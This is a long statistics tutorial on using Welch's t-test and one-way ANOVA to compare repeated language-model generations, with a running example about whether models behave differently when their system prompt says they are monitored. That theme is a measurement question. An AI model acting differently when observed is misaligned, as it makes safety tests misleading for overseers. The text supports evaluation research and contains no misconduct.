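# Welch's t-test and one-way ANOVA for comparing language model outputs when the samples are repeated generations

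## What is being compared when a model is sampled many times

Welch's t-test and one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) test whether the averages of groups of numbers differ by more than chance would explain. Welch's t-test compares two groups, and one-way ANOVA is the usual choice for three or more. Researchers use both to find out whether changing a setting changes a large language model's output. They choose two or more conditions, such as two system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), generate many responses under each, turn every response into a number and compare the averages.

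Statisticians devised these tests mainly for data in which each number comes from a separate person, plant or machine part. With a language model, a researcher can collect a thousand numbers at little cost by sending the same question a thousand times. How strongly those numbers support a conclusion depends on which conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model answers differently when its system prompt contains the sentence "this conversation is monitored". Half the responses come from a system prompt with that sentence (the monitored condition) and half from an otherwise identical prompt without it (the unmonitored condition). Each response gets a quality rating from 0 to 10. People often change their behavior when they know they are being observed, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. If models do too, safety tests may not show how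 they behave in ordinary use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) manipulated how strongly three open models registered that they were under test, and the effect on behavior differed from model to model.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

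Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy customer service example with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. More than a third of runs would therefore begin with a token other than the most likely one. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a small early difference can lead to a quite different response.

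The temperature setting controls how much the random draw affects the output. In the same toy case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 0.453. Near zero, the decoder almost always picks the most probable token. Even then, a commercial service may return different texts for the same prompt. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and that this variation affects the calculation.

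*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between generations, unless the model at that temperature is what the researcher wants to study. In its example, the model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the set. At temperature zero, a question that the model got right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one that it always gets wrong. This makes repeated answers agree but triples the variance between questions.

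Each prompt, under each condition, has a distribution of possible responses, and a generation is one draw from it. Generations from fresh conversations may well be independent draws, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cautions that this does not make them equivalent to answers from different people.

### From text to a score

A program can compute some scores with a simple rule, such as counting characters or recording 1 for an answer that matches a key and 0 for one that doesn't. For qualities such as helpfulness, the scores come from human readers or an LLM judge, a language model that rates responses. An LLM judge can give the same text different ratings on different runs, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists such judges among the sources of uncertainty in AI evaluation.

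The order of the conditions can depend on which score is used. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran an experiment similar to the monitored-conversation example. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. There were five system prompts, each describing different observers, and 20 debates per prompt. One score was average message length. Another was the change in vocabulary diversity (distinct words divided by total words) from the first round to the last. When the prompt described an audience of researchers who were not monitoring the debate, messages were the longest (1,239 characters on average, against roughly 1,200 in the other conditions), but vocabulary diversity rose the least.

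### How the data are laid out

Say the researcher in the monitoring example writes 20 prompts and generates 10 responses to each under both conditions. That makes 400 ratings, 200 per condition. Part of the data might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Condition | Prompt | Ratings of the 10 generations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 1. Explain a tax form | 8, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7, 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8.0 |
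| Monitored | 2. Fix a short program | 5, 6, 4, 5, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| Monitored | 3 to 20 | … | … |
| Unmonitored | 1. Explain a tax form | 7, 8, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7 | 7.4 |
| Unmonitored | 2. Fix a short program | 5, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.1 |
| Unmonitored | 3 to 20 | … | … |

Ratings of the same prompt are close together, while ratings of the two prompts differ by two or three points. The monitoring sentence raises ratings by 0.6 on the tax form but lowers them by 0.1 on the program. A spreadsheet with 200 ratings in each of two columns would not show these differences between prompts. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps repeated runs grouped by prompt by default. It averages the runs of each prompt before combining the prompts, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* sets out.

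The example has a crossed design, meaning that the same prompts run under every condition. So does the experiment in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), where models answered each of 80 user prompts under all three system prompts. In a nested design, each condition has its own prompts. Some medical trials use a nested design in which each therapist delivers only one treatment. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* says this avoids contamination between treatments and can save on training. There is little risk of contamination with a language model that starts each conversation afresh, because it carries nothing over from one condition to the next. Nested designs still occur with language models, for example when a company compares this month's user conversations with last month's.

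*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two situations to school exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the higher score may only mean that last year's questions were easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better.

### The statistical vocabulary

Both tests compare conditions by their mean scores, where the mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. For the tax-form prompt, the means are 8.0 and 7.4. The variance measures how widely the scores scatter, and is roughly their average squared distance from the mean. For the ten monitored tax-form ratings, the variance is 0.44 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.67.

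A second batch of ten generations would have a slightly different mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean over many repetitions of the study, and it helps us judge how far an estimate may be from the true value. If the scores are independent, we can estimate the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of the number of scores, which gives 0.21 here.

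A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many valid uses, captures the true value 95% of the time. Researchers use it to show which values are reasonably compatible with the data. In large samples, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With ten scores, the multiplier is about 2.26, so the interval for the monitored tax-form mean runs from about 7.5 to 8.5.

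The null hypothesis is usually that there is no difference, which here means that the monitoring sentence leaves the mean rating unchanged. The p-value measures how surprising the data are under that hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the null hypothesis. For the two sets of tax-form ratings, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the monitoring sentence made no difference to the mean rating on that prompt and the other assumptions held, a gap at least this large relative to its standard error, in either direction, would occur in about 4% of repetitions.

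By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when none exists. It is the basic check on whether a test works, and with a threshold of 0.05 it should be no more than 5%. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers use it to decide how much data to collect. Even studies with good power can disagree. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is a 32% chance that one finds it and the other does not.

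A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true, or that there is a 4% chance that the result was produced by chance alone. A p-value also doesn't measure how large or important a difference is, and a value above 0.05 doesn't show that there is no effect. These mistakes are very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

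In the observer experiment, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's ANOVA on vocabulary change gave a p-value of 0.031 across the five conditions. That is some evidence that the conditions are not all alike, but it doesn't show which of them differ. Vocabulary diversity rose by 24.9% when the system prompt described strict observation by university researchers and by 20.6% when it denied any observation. Most readers would care about this comparison between monitored and unmonitored output, but it remained unresolved because the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The only significant difference was between strict observation and the passive audience.

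A p-value depends on the standard error used to calculate it. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3. With a standard error of 2 the p-value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003. An analyst who understates the standard error by half can therefore make an unremarkable result look strong. The right standard error depends on which parts of the study could have come out differently.

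### Two questions about the same ratings

The researcher with 400 ratings could be asking whether the monitoring sentence changes the model's average rating on these 20 prompts. To repeat the study for this fixed-prompt question, the researcher would send the same 20 prompts again, and the results would vary only because of the new generations and any randomness in the judge. Or the researcher could be asking whether the sentence changes the average rating over the wider range of requests that the 20 prompts represent. For this prompt-population question, a repetition would also use 20 different prompts, which could produce a different average effect, since the sentence seems to help on the tax form but not on the program.

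In an example from Wang, model A answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B is certainly better on those 100 questions. But with another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's total would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two is poor evidence that B is better in general.

Sometimes the fixed-prompt question is the right one. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, and a company that sends the same dozen prompts every night is in a similar position. Usually, though, researchers choose prompts as examples of something broader. Miller bases his analysis on this idea, treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise uses the prompt, never the single generation, as its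 unit of analysis.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same distinction for test scores. Its *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of a longer publication on evaluation statistics, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two measures but wants them to state their choice.

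Whether the t-test is valid therefore depends on which question the researcher is using it to answer. With the same data and the same p-value, a test that pools all 400 ratings can keep its false positive rate within 5% for the fixed-prompt question but far exceed 5% for the prompt-population question.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's debates are an extreme case, because all 100 had the same topic. Twenty debates per condition can show how the five system prompts affect GPT-5.2 when it argues about machine consciousness. But Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also draw lessons for AI auditing in general, and the data are much too narrow for that. Another thousand debates about consciousness would not show whether the effect also appears with other topics, such as tax policy.

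## How Welch's t-test works and when it is valid

The tax-form prompt, with ten monitored and ten unmonitored ratings, is the simplest case: one prompt, two conditions, and generations drawn independently. A single prompt can only answer the fixed-prompt question. Welch's t-test takes the difference between the two mean scores and divides it by the standard error of that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

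Here m₁ and m₂ are the means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of generations. Each term under the root is the squared standard error of one mean. The two terms add because the samples are independent. For the tax form, the difference is 0.6 and its standard error is 0.27, so t is 2.25.

To turn t into a p-value, we need to know how much t would vary if the true means were equal. If we knew the true variances and the scores followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, t would follow a normal distribution too. In practice we estimate the variances, and when an estimate is too small, t comes out too large. The t distribution allows for this by giving more probability to extreme values. How much more depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data hold about the variance. A sample of n scores has n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the p-value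 to fall below 0.05, t must exceed 2.23 with 10 degrees of freedom, or 2.01 with 48.

Welch's test gets its degrees of freedom, ν, from the Welch–Satterthwaite equation. Writing v₁ for s₁²/n₁ and v₂ for s₂²/n₂:

ν = (v₁ + v₂)² / (v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1))

If most of the uncertainty comes from one sample, ν falls toward that sample's own degrees of freedom. ν always lies between the smaller sample size minus 1 and n₁ + n₂ − 2. For the tax form, ν is 16.9, and the maximum is 18.

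Student's t-test, the older method, assumes that both conditions have the same true variance. It therefore combines the two sample variances into one pooled estimate, in which the larger sample counts for more:

pooled variance = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Student's t-test replaces both s₁² and s₂² in the formula for t with a single pooled variance, and always uses n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom.

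### A worked example

Suppose condition A takes little compute and gets 40 generations, while condition B uses a slow, compute-heavy reasoning setting and gets 10. The scores in A have a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The scores in B have a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0.

| Step | Student's test | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Variance used | (39 × 1.0² + 9 × 2.0²) / 48 = 1.5625 for both | 1.0 for A, 4.0 for B |
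| Squared standard error of A's mean | 1.5625 / 40 = 0.039 | 1.0 / 40 = 0.025 |
| Squared standard error of B's mean | 1.5625 / 10 = 0.156 | 4.0 / 10 = 0.400 |
| Standard error of the difference | √0.195 = 0.442 | √0.425 = 0.652 |
| t | 1.0 / 0.442 = 2.26 | 1.0 / 0.652 = 1.53 |
| Degrees of freedom | 40 + 10 − 2 = 48 | 0.425² / (0.025²/39 + 0.400²/9) = 10.15 |
| p-value (two-sided) | 0.03 | 0.16 |
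| 95% confidence interval | 0.11 to 1.89 | −0.45 to 2.45 |

The two tests give different p-values mainly because they estimate the standard error of B's mean differently. In Welch's test, the squared standard error is 0.400, because B has only ten scores and they are widely scattered. In Student's test it is 0.156, because the pooled variance comes mostly from the 40 tightly grouped scores in A. The rest of the difference comes from the degrees of freedom. Welch's t of 1.53 gives a p-value of 0.16 on 10 degrees of freedom, but would give 0.13 on the 48 that Student's test uses.

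If the true standard deviations are 1 and 2, Student's test with these sample sizes would report a difference about 18% of the time when none exists. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the larger sample is the more variable one, Student's p-value is 0.13 and Welch's is 0.03. Student's test would then miss a difference that the data support fairly well.

With equal sample sizes, Student's and Welch's tests give the same t statistic, because the pooled variance is then the simple average of the two sample variances. Only the degrees of freedom differ. If the researcher had split the 50 generations evenly and found the same means and standard deviations, both tests would have given a t of 2.24. Student's test would have used 48 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.030, and Welch's would have used 35, for a p-value of 0.032.

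### Why the degrees of freedom are approximate

When two normal populations have the same variance, that variance cancels out of Student's t, and the t distribution is exactly right. When the variances differ, the distribution of t depends on the ratio of the true variances, which the analyst doesn't know. Statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem, after Walter-Ulrich Behrens (1929) and Ronald Fisher (1935).

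Welch's method makes two approximations. First, it replaces the complicated distribution of the estimated squared standard error, v₁ + v₂, with a scaled chi-squared distribution that has the same mean and variance. (A single sample variance from normal data follows a scaled chi-squared distribution.) Matching the mean and variance gives a formula for ν in terms of the true variances. Second, the method substitutes the sample variances for the true ones, so ν changes from one repetition of a study to the next. *A Laplace equation approach to the Behrens–Fisher problem* (2026), which derives the exact distribution of the statistic, had to recalculate ν for every simulated pair of samples to compare Welch's method with the exact distribution.

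The approximation is good even in small samples. *Revisiting the Behrens-Fisher Problem* (2026) tested Welch's 95% confidence intervals on simulated normal data over a range of variance ratios. The intervals contained the true difference at least 94.4% of the time with samples of 5 and 15, and at least 94.9% of the time with samples of 10 and 10. An analyst who needs guaranteed coverage can use Hsu's method, which sets the degrees of freedom to the smaller sample size minus 1. Its intervals are typically wider, but their coverage stayed at 95% or above throughout the simulations. In the worked example, Hsu's method uses 9 degrees of freedom instead of 10.15, and the p-value is still 0.16.

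### Why conditions differ in spread

Many settings that researchers vary, most obviously temperature, affect the spread of a model's scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had an LLM judge score each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01. But the size of the effect is hard to predict. In a word-association task, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that temperature affected variability differently in different models. When *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark structured physics questions, the average marking error hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8.

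The format of the prompt also affects how much outputs vary. An instruction to answer in under 100 words limits how much response lengths can vary. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) asked models to predict users' ratings in six repeated runs. The predictions tended to vary more when the prompt included written reviews as well as scores.

Occasional refusals can greatly increase the spread of ratings. Suppose a model's ratings on a prompt average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.67. A new system prompt then makes the model refuse one time in ten, and each refusal is rated 0. The mean falls only to 7.2, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.5.

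Sample sizes often become unequal for the same reasons, because models produce more output that can't be scored at high temperatures. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a Qwen model that lost so many answers at high temperature that the smallest group shrank to nine in one run and to none in another. A high-temperature condition can therefore have both the larger variance and the smaller sample, the combination that raises the false positive rate of Student's test.

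### The case for using Welch's test by default

The main evidence comes from simulations in which the true means are equal, so that every significant result is a false positive. Ruxton (2006), in *The unequal variance t-test is an underused alternative to Student’s t-test*, reproduces rates from earlier simulations with normal data. The software company Minitab ran its own for *2-Sample t-Test*, a white paper on its choice of method, with 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination of sample sizes and standard deviations. Some of the results with normal data were:

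| Source | Sample sizes | True standard deviations | Student's false positives | Welch's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruxton | 11 and 21 | 1 and 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Ruxton | 11 and 21 | 4 and 1 | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Ruxton | 11 and 21 | 1 and 4 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Ruxton | 11 and 11 | 4 and 1 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Minitab | 5 and 10 | 2 and 1 | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Minitab | 20 and 40 | 2 and 1 | 10.7% | 4.8% |

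The false positive rate of Welch's test stays close to 5% in every row. Student's test stays close to 5% only when the variances or the sample sizes are equal, or nearly so. The last two rows show that collecting four times as many scores, in the same two-to-one ratio, leaves the false positive rate of Student's test at about 11%.

Even modest differences in spread can distort the false positive rate of Student's t-test. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, ran 50,000 repetitions per setting. With samples of 10 and 60, the rate reached almost 19% when the smaller sample's standard deviation was 1.8 times that of the larger. With samples of 10 and 100, a ratio of just 1.05 changed the rate noticeably.

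Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) reached the same conclusion from their own simulations in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch’s t-test Instead of Student’s t-test*. They argue that equal variances are rare in psychology, and that Welch's test loses little when the variances are equal. Some language model research already uses unequal-variance t-tests. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, used them to check whether models predicted the preferences of college-educated and other participants equally well.

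Welch's test has slightly less power than Student's test when the variances are equal and the sample sizes are not. Minitab calculated the power of both tests to detect a difference of one standard deviation. With 10 scores in each group, both had 56% power. With 10 scores in one group and 40 in the other, Student's test had 79% and Welch's 75%. In large samples the difference nearly disappears, even if one sample is four times the size of the other. When the variances are equal, a researcher who generates the same number of outputs under both conditions loses no power by using Welch's test.

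There are two objections to using Welch's test by default. First, it can produce too many false positives when scores are skewed and sample sizes are unequal. Curtis (2024) found this with count data from genetics, where Student's test did much better. Second, *Supplementary data for the paper Why psychologists should not default to Welch’s* (2025) argues that equal means with unequal variances is an implausible hypothesis, because groups that differ in spread usually differ in their means as well.

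That claim is less convincing for language models than for groups of people, because temperature can change the spread of a model's answers without moving their average much. In the sycophancy experiment, the judge's scores became about fourteen times as variable, yet their averages ranked the responses about as accurately as before. How an answer is scored can have a similar effect. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated shoppers and measured demand both from the product the model chose and from the probabilities it assigned to the products. At a temperature of 1, the two measures had nearly the same mean, but the one based on choices had a much larger standard deviation.

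### Why not test the variances first?

Some textbooks and software packages recommend first checking whether the variances are equal, often with Levene's test. This tests whether scores lie farther from their group's mean, on average, in one group than in the other. The analyst then uses Student's test if the variances seem equal and Welch's test if they don't.

Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, simulated this two-step procedure with samples of different sizes and unequal variances. The procedure failed to keep the false positive rate at the intended level and usually made it worse. Small samples are part of the problem, because they give poor estimates of the true variances. When Zimmerman and Zumbo drew samples of 8 and 12 from populations with equal variances, the ratio of the sample standard deviations averaged 1.04 but had a standard deviation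 of 0.39. Many of those pairs would appear to have unequal variances. In other cases the preliminary test will miss a real difference, and the analyst will use Student's test when it is least reliable.

When a check for equal variances decides which t-test to use, the choice of check can determine whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one teaching example with twelve scores per group, Levene's test gives p = 0.030, which points to Welch's test, and Welch's test gives p = 0.051. The Brown–Forsythe version, which measures distances from the median, gives p = 0.071, which points to Student's test, and Student's test gives p = 0.046. Rasch, Kubinger and Moder (2009), in *The two-sample t test*, object more generally that checking assumptions on the same data leaves the final error rates unknown.

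Running both t-tests and reporting the better result is also a mistake, because it increases false positives. With samples of 10 and 60 and the smaller sample 1.1 times as variable, Zimmerman and Zumbo found a false positive rate of about 8% for this approach, 7% for Student's test alone and 5% for Welch's. Choosing Welch's test before seeing the data is simpler and safer.

### What the correction does not fix

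Welch's test drops the assumption of equal variances. It keeps the others, and its correction does nothing to protect against their failure:

- The generations within each condition are independent of one another. A pooled analysis of many prompts can break this assumption, depending on the question, because generations of the same prompt tend to have similar scores.
- The two samples are independent of each other. If each response in one condition is a rewrite of a response in the other, the scores come in pairs and call for a paired test.
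- The sample means vary roughly as a normal distribution would predict. Skewed, bounded or pass/fail scores can upset this in small samples.
- The scores that are missing are not special. If the researcher drops refusals or garbled answers, the test compares only the generations that survived.
- The scoring treats both conditions alike. An LLM judge that favors long answers will give higher ratings to the condition with longer answers, whether or not they are better.
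- The researcher fixed the number of generations in advance. Generating more until the p-value drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate.

Missing scores need particular attention because failed generations are routinely dropped. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat experiments on human decision-making. It tracked the share of runs that gave valid numbers and notes that its comparisons apply only to those runs. If a monitoring sentence made a model refuse its hardest requests, the average of the remaining ratings could rise without any answer improving.

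### When every generation gets the same score

At low temperatures, and sometimes at ordinary ones, all generations in a condition may receive the same score. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) asked a model to read sentences about people and rate their ability. In the conditions that used the word "only", every response was identical at a temperature of 1.0. On a subset of items, the answers remained very stable at temperatures up to 2.0. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, raising the temperature may not produce any others.

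When one sample has zero variance, Welch's formula still works and becomes a one-sample t-test of the other sample against a fixed number. Suppose all ten monitored ratings of the tax form had been 8, while the unmonitored ratings still had a mean of 7.4 and a variance of 0.27. The monitored term under the root would be zero, the standard error would fall to 0.16, and t would be 3.67 on 9 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.005.

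That p-value is calculated as if the monitored mean were known exactly, but ten identical ratings can't establish that. A model with a 26% chance of giving a rating other than 8 each time would still give ten 8s in a row about 5% of the time, so the true standard error could be much larger than 0.16.

Welch's t-test fails when both samples have zero variance, because it divides the difference in means by a standard error of zero. The resulting t is infinite if the means differ and undefined if they are equal. Some packages stop with an error, while others return a p-value of zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence but only reflects the lack of variation in the samples.

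Very small variances cause a milder form of the same problem. Researchers often report the size of an effect as the difference between means divided by the standard deviation. With the judge's scores in the sycophancy experiment, a gap of 0.1 points would be 1.4 standard deviations at the lowest temperature and 0.1 at the highest. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that low variance inflates effect sizes and that identical answers make them impossible to compute. It used several temperatures from 0.1 upward for this reason. But raising the temperature also changes the behavior under study.

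If a model is fully deterministic at temperature zero, one generation per condition is enough to compare the conditions on a fixed prompt, and the researcher can report the two scores without a t-test. Hosted models may not be deterministic even at temperature zero, so it is worth running the prompt several times to check and reporting how many runs agreed.

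## How one-way ANOVA works with three or more conditions

One-way ANOVA tests a single null hypothesis, that all the conditions have the same true mean. "One-way" means that the conditions differ in one respect, such as the system prompt. A researcher could instead run Welch's t-test on every pair of conditions, but each test adds another chance of a false positive, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three conditions to ten with five and 45 with ten.

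Suppose the researcher with the tax-form prompt adds a third system prompt, which says that the conversation will be deleted afterwards. Its ten generations get ratings of 8, 7, 8, 8, 7, 8, 7, 8, 8 and 7, for a mean of 7.6. The monitored mean is still 8.0 and the unmonitored mean 7.4.

### The F statistic

ANOVA starts by splitting each score's distance from the grand mean (the mean of all the scores) into two parts:

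xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − x̄)

Here xᵢⱼ is score number j in condition i, mᵢ is the mean of that condition and x̄ is the grand mean. If we square both sides and add up over all the scores, the cross-products cancel, because the distances of scores from their own condition's mean always sum to zero. That leaves:

Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄)² = Σnᵢ(mᵢ − x̄)² + Σ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²

The total sum of squares equals a between-condition sum plus a within-condition sum. With k conditions and N scores in all, the between-condition sum has k − 1 degrees of freedom, since the grand mean and all but one of the condition means fix the last one. The within-condition sum has N − k, because each condition uses up one degree of freedom on its own mean. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and F is the ratio of the two:

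F = [Σnᵢ(mᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ(nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / (N − k)]

For the three sets of tax-form ratings, the results are:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between conditions | 1.87 | 2 | 0.933 | 2.86 | 0.07 |
| Within conditions | 8.80 | 27 | 0.326 | | |
| Total | 10.67 | 29 | | | |

When the null hypothesis is true and the conditions have equal variances, both mean squares estimate σ², the variance of a single score, so their ratio, F, should be near 1. The within-condition mean square is the pooled variance from Student's t-test, extended to more groups. The between-condition mean square is n times the variance of the condition means, which estimates σ² because the mean of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n. If the true means differ, the between-condition mean square grows and the within-condition one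 doesn't, so only large values of F are evidence against the null hypothesis. For normal scores, the p-value comes from the F distribution with k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom.

With two conditions, F is the square of Student's t. The monitored and unmonitored ratings gave a t of 2.25, and an ANOVA on those 20 ratings gives an F of 5.06, which is 2.25², with the same p-value of 0.04.

### What a significant F does and does not establish

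Adding the third system prompt raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, although the monitored and unmonitored ratings stayed the same. The new mean lies between the other two, so it adds little variation between conditions but still uses a degree of freedom. The F-test tests for any difference among the means, and it can miss one that a test of a single pair would detect. It can also be significant when no pair is, for instance when the difference is between the average of two conditions and the average of the other three.

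A significant F is evidence that at least one true mean differs from the others, but as Emory University's *Analysis of Variance (One-way ANOVA)* explains, it doesn't show which means differ. F also doesn't depend on the order of the conditions. If they are temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, swapping the labels leaves F unchanged, so a researcher who expects scores to fall steadily as temperature rises should test for that trend directly.

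### What unequal variances do to F

F relies on one pooled variance, so it has the same weakness as Student's t-test. The problem is easiest to see in the average values of the two mean squares when all true means are equal. Take three conditions with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, and 90 normally distributed scores divided among them in different ways:

| Sample sizes (the last condition has the standard deviation of 2) | Average between-condition mean square | Average within-condition mean square | Approximate false positive rate |
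|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6% |
| 40, 40, 10 | 2.33 | 1.31 | 18% |
| 10, 40, 40 | 1.83 | 2.34 | 3% |

As with Student's t-test, false positives are most common when the most variable condition has the fewest scores. Those few scores have little effect on the pooled variance, but their mean is imprecise and adds a lot to the variation between conditions, so F is too large on average.

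Equal sample sizes give less protection against unequal variances than they do with two conditions. The two mean squares are equal on average, but the false positive rate is slightly above 5% because one unusually variable condition makes extreme values of F more common. The excess is usually small when the variances rise gradually across conditions, and larger when one condition is far more variable than the rest. The latter could well happen when comparing several ordinary system prompts with one that sometimes triggers refusals.

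### Welch's ANOVA

Welch published an extension of the t-test to several conditions in 1951. It drops the pooled variance and gives each condition a weight, the inverse of the squared standard error of its mean:

wᵢ = nᵢ / sᵢ², with W = Σwᵢ

A condition with many, tightly grouped scores gets a large weight. The weights replace the sample sizes in the grand mean:

m̃ = Σwᵢmᵢ / W

Because the weights are themselves estimates, the method needs a correction. It depends on a quantity that shrinks toward zero as the samples grow:

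Λ = Σ[(1 − wᵢ/W)² / (nᵢ − 1)]

The test statistic is then:

F_W = [Σwᵢ(mᵢ − m̃)² / (k − 1)] / [1 + 2(k − 2)Λ / (k² − 1)]

The p-value comes from an F distribution with k − 1 and (k² − 1)/(3Λ) degrees of freedom. The second value is usually fractional and well below N − k. With two conditions, the correction in the denominator disappears and F_W equals the square of Welch's t.

The most extensive evidence for using Welch's ANOVA by default comes from Delacre and co-authors (2019), who followed up their 2017 work on t-tests by simulating 3,840 scenarios a million times each. The scenarios had two to five conditions, various distributions, and standard deviations that differed by a factor of up to four. When variances were unequal, the ordinary F test's false positive rate was too high or too low, depending on which condition had the larger sample, while the rate for Welch's ANOVA generally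 stayed close to 5%. When variances were equal and scores were normal, Welch's ANOVA had slightly less power than the F test. It was better at detecting a condition with a higher mean if that condition was less variable than the others, because it then gave that condition more weight. This doesn't affect the F test in the same way.

Few researchers seem to take unequal variances into account. Delacre and co-authors looked at 116 articles published in a leading social psychology journal in 2016. About one in seven reported a one-way F test, and only one article indicated that it had considered unequal variances.

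The main weakness of Welch's ANOVA is its sensitivity to skewed scores. Delacre and co-authors warn that it may not control false positives in skewed data with fewer than 50 scores per condition, or fewer than 100 if there are more than four conditions. *Applying univariate vs. multivariate statistics to investigate therapeutic efficacy in (pre)clinical trials*, a simulation of animal trials, found slightly more false positives when the data were lognormal (with a long right tail) and the variances were very unequal.

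Nguyen, Kim and colleagues (2020) reached a different recommendation in *Empirical Comparison of Tests for One-Factor ANOVA Under Heterogeneity and Non-Normality*. They compared thirteen tests on four or six conditions averaging 10 or 20 scores each. When the variances were equal, the ordinary F test was among the best, even with non-normal scores. When the variances were unequal, they preferred structured means modeling, which fits one common mean to all the conditions, allows their variances to differ, and measures how badly that model fits. In earlier studies they review, such methods did better than Welch's ANOVA mainly with skewed scores, and both controlled false positives reasonably well with normal scores. Welch's ANOVA is much easier to run because nearly all statistics packages include it, and I expect most language model studies with roughly symmetric scores to lose little by using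 it.

### Five descriptions of an observer

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's observer experiment shows both tests at work on model output. Each debate ran for ten rounds, or 40 messages, at a temperature of 0.7. All four copies of the model received the same system prompt, and only its notice about who was observing changed between conditions. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report these means and standard deviations (SD) across debates:

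| What the system prompt described | Change in vocabulary diversity (SD) | Message length in characters (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict observation by university researchers | 24.91% (5.39) | 1,205 (18.5) |
| Observation by unnamed observers | 24.22% (7.85) | 1,208 (11.6) |
| Observation by an automated AI auditor | 22.19% (9.30) | 1,201 (17.4) |
| No observation | 20.60% (7.71) | 1,198 (17.5) |
| A passive audience of researchers | 17.74% (8.04) | 1,239 (16.7) |

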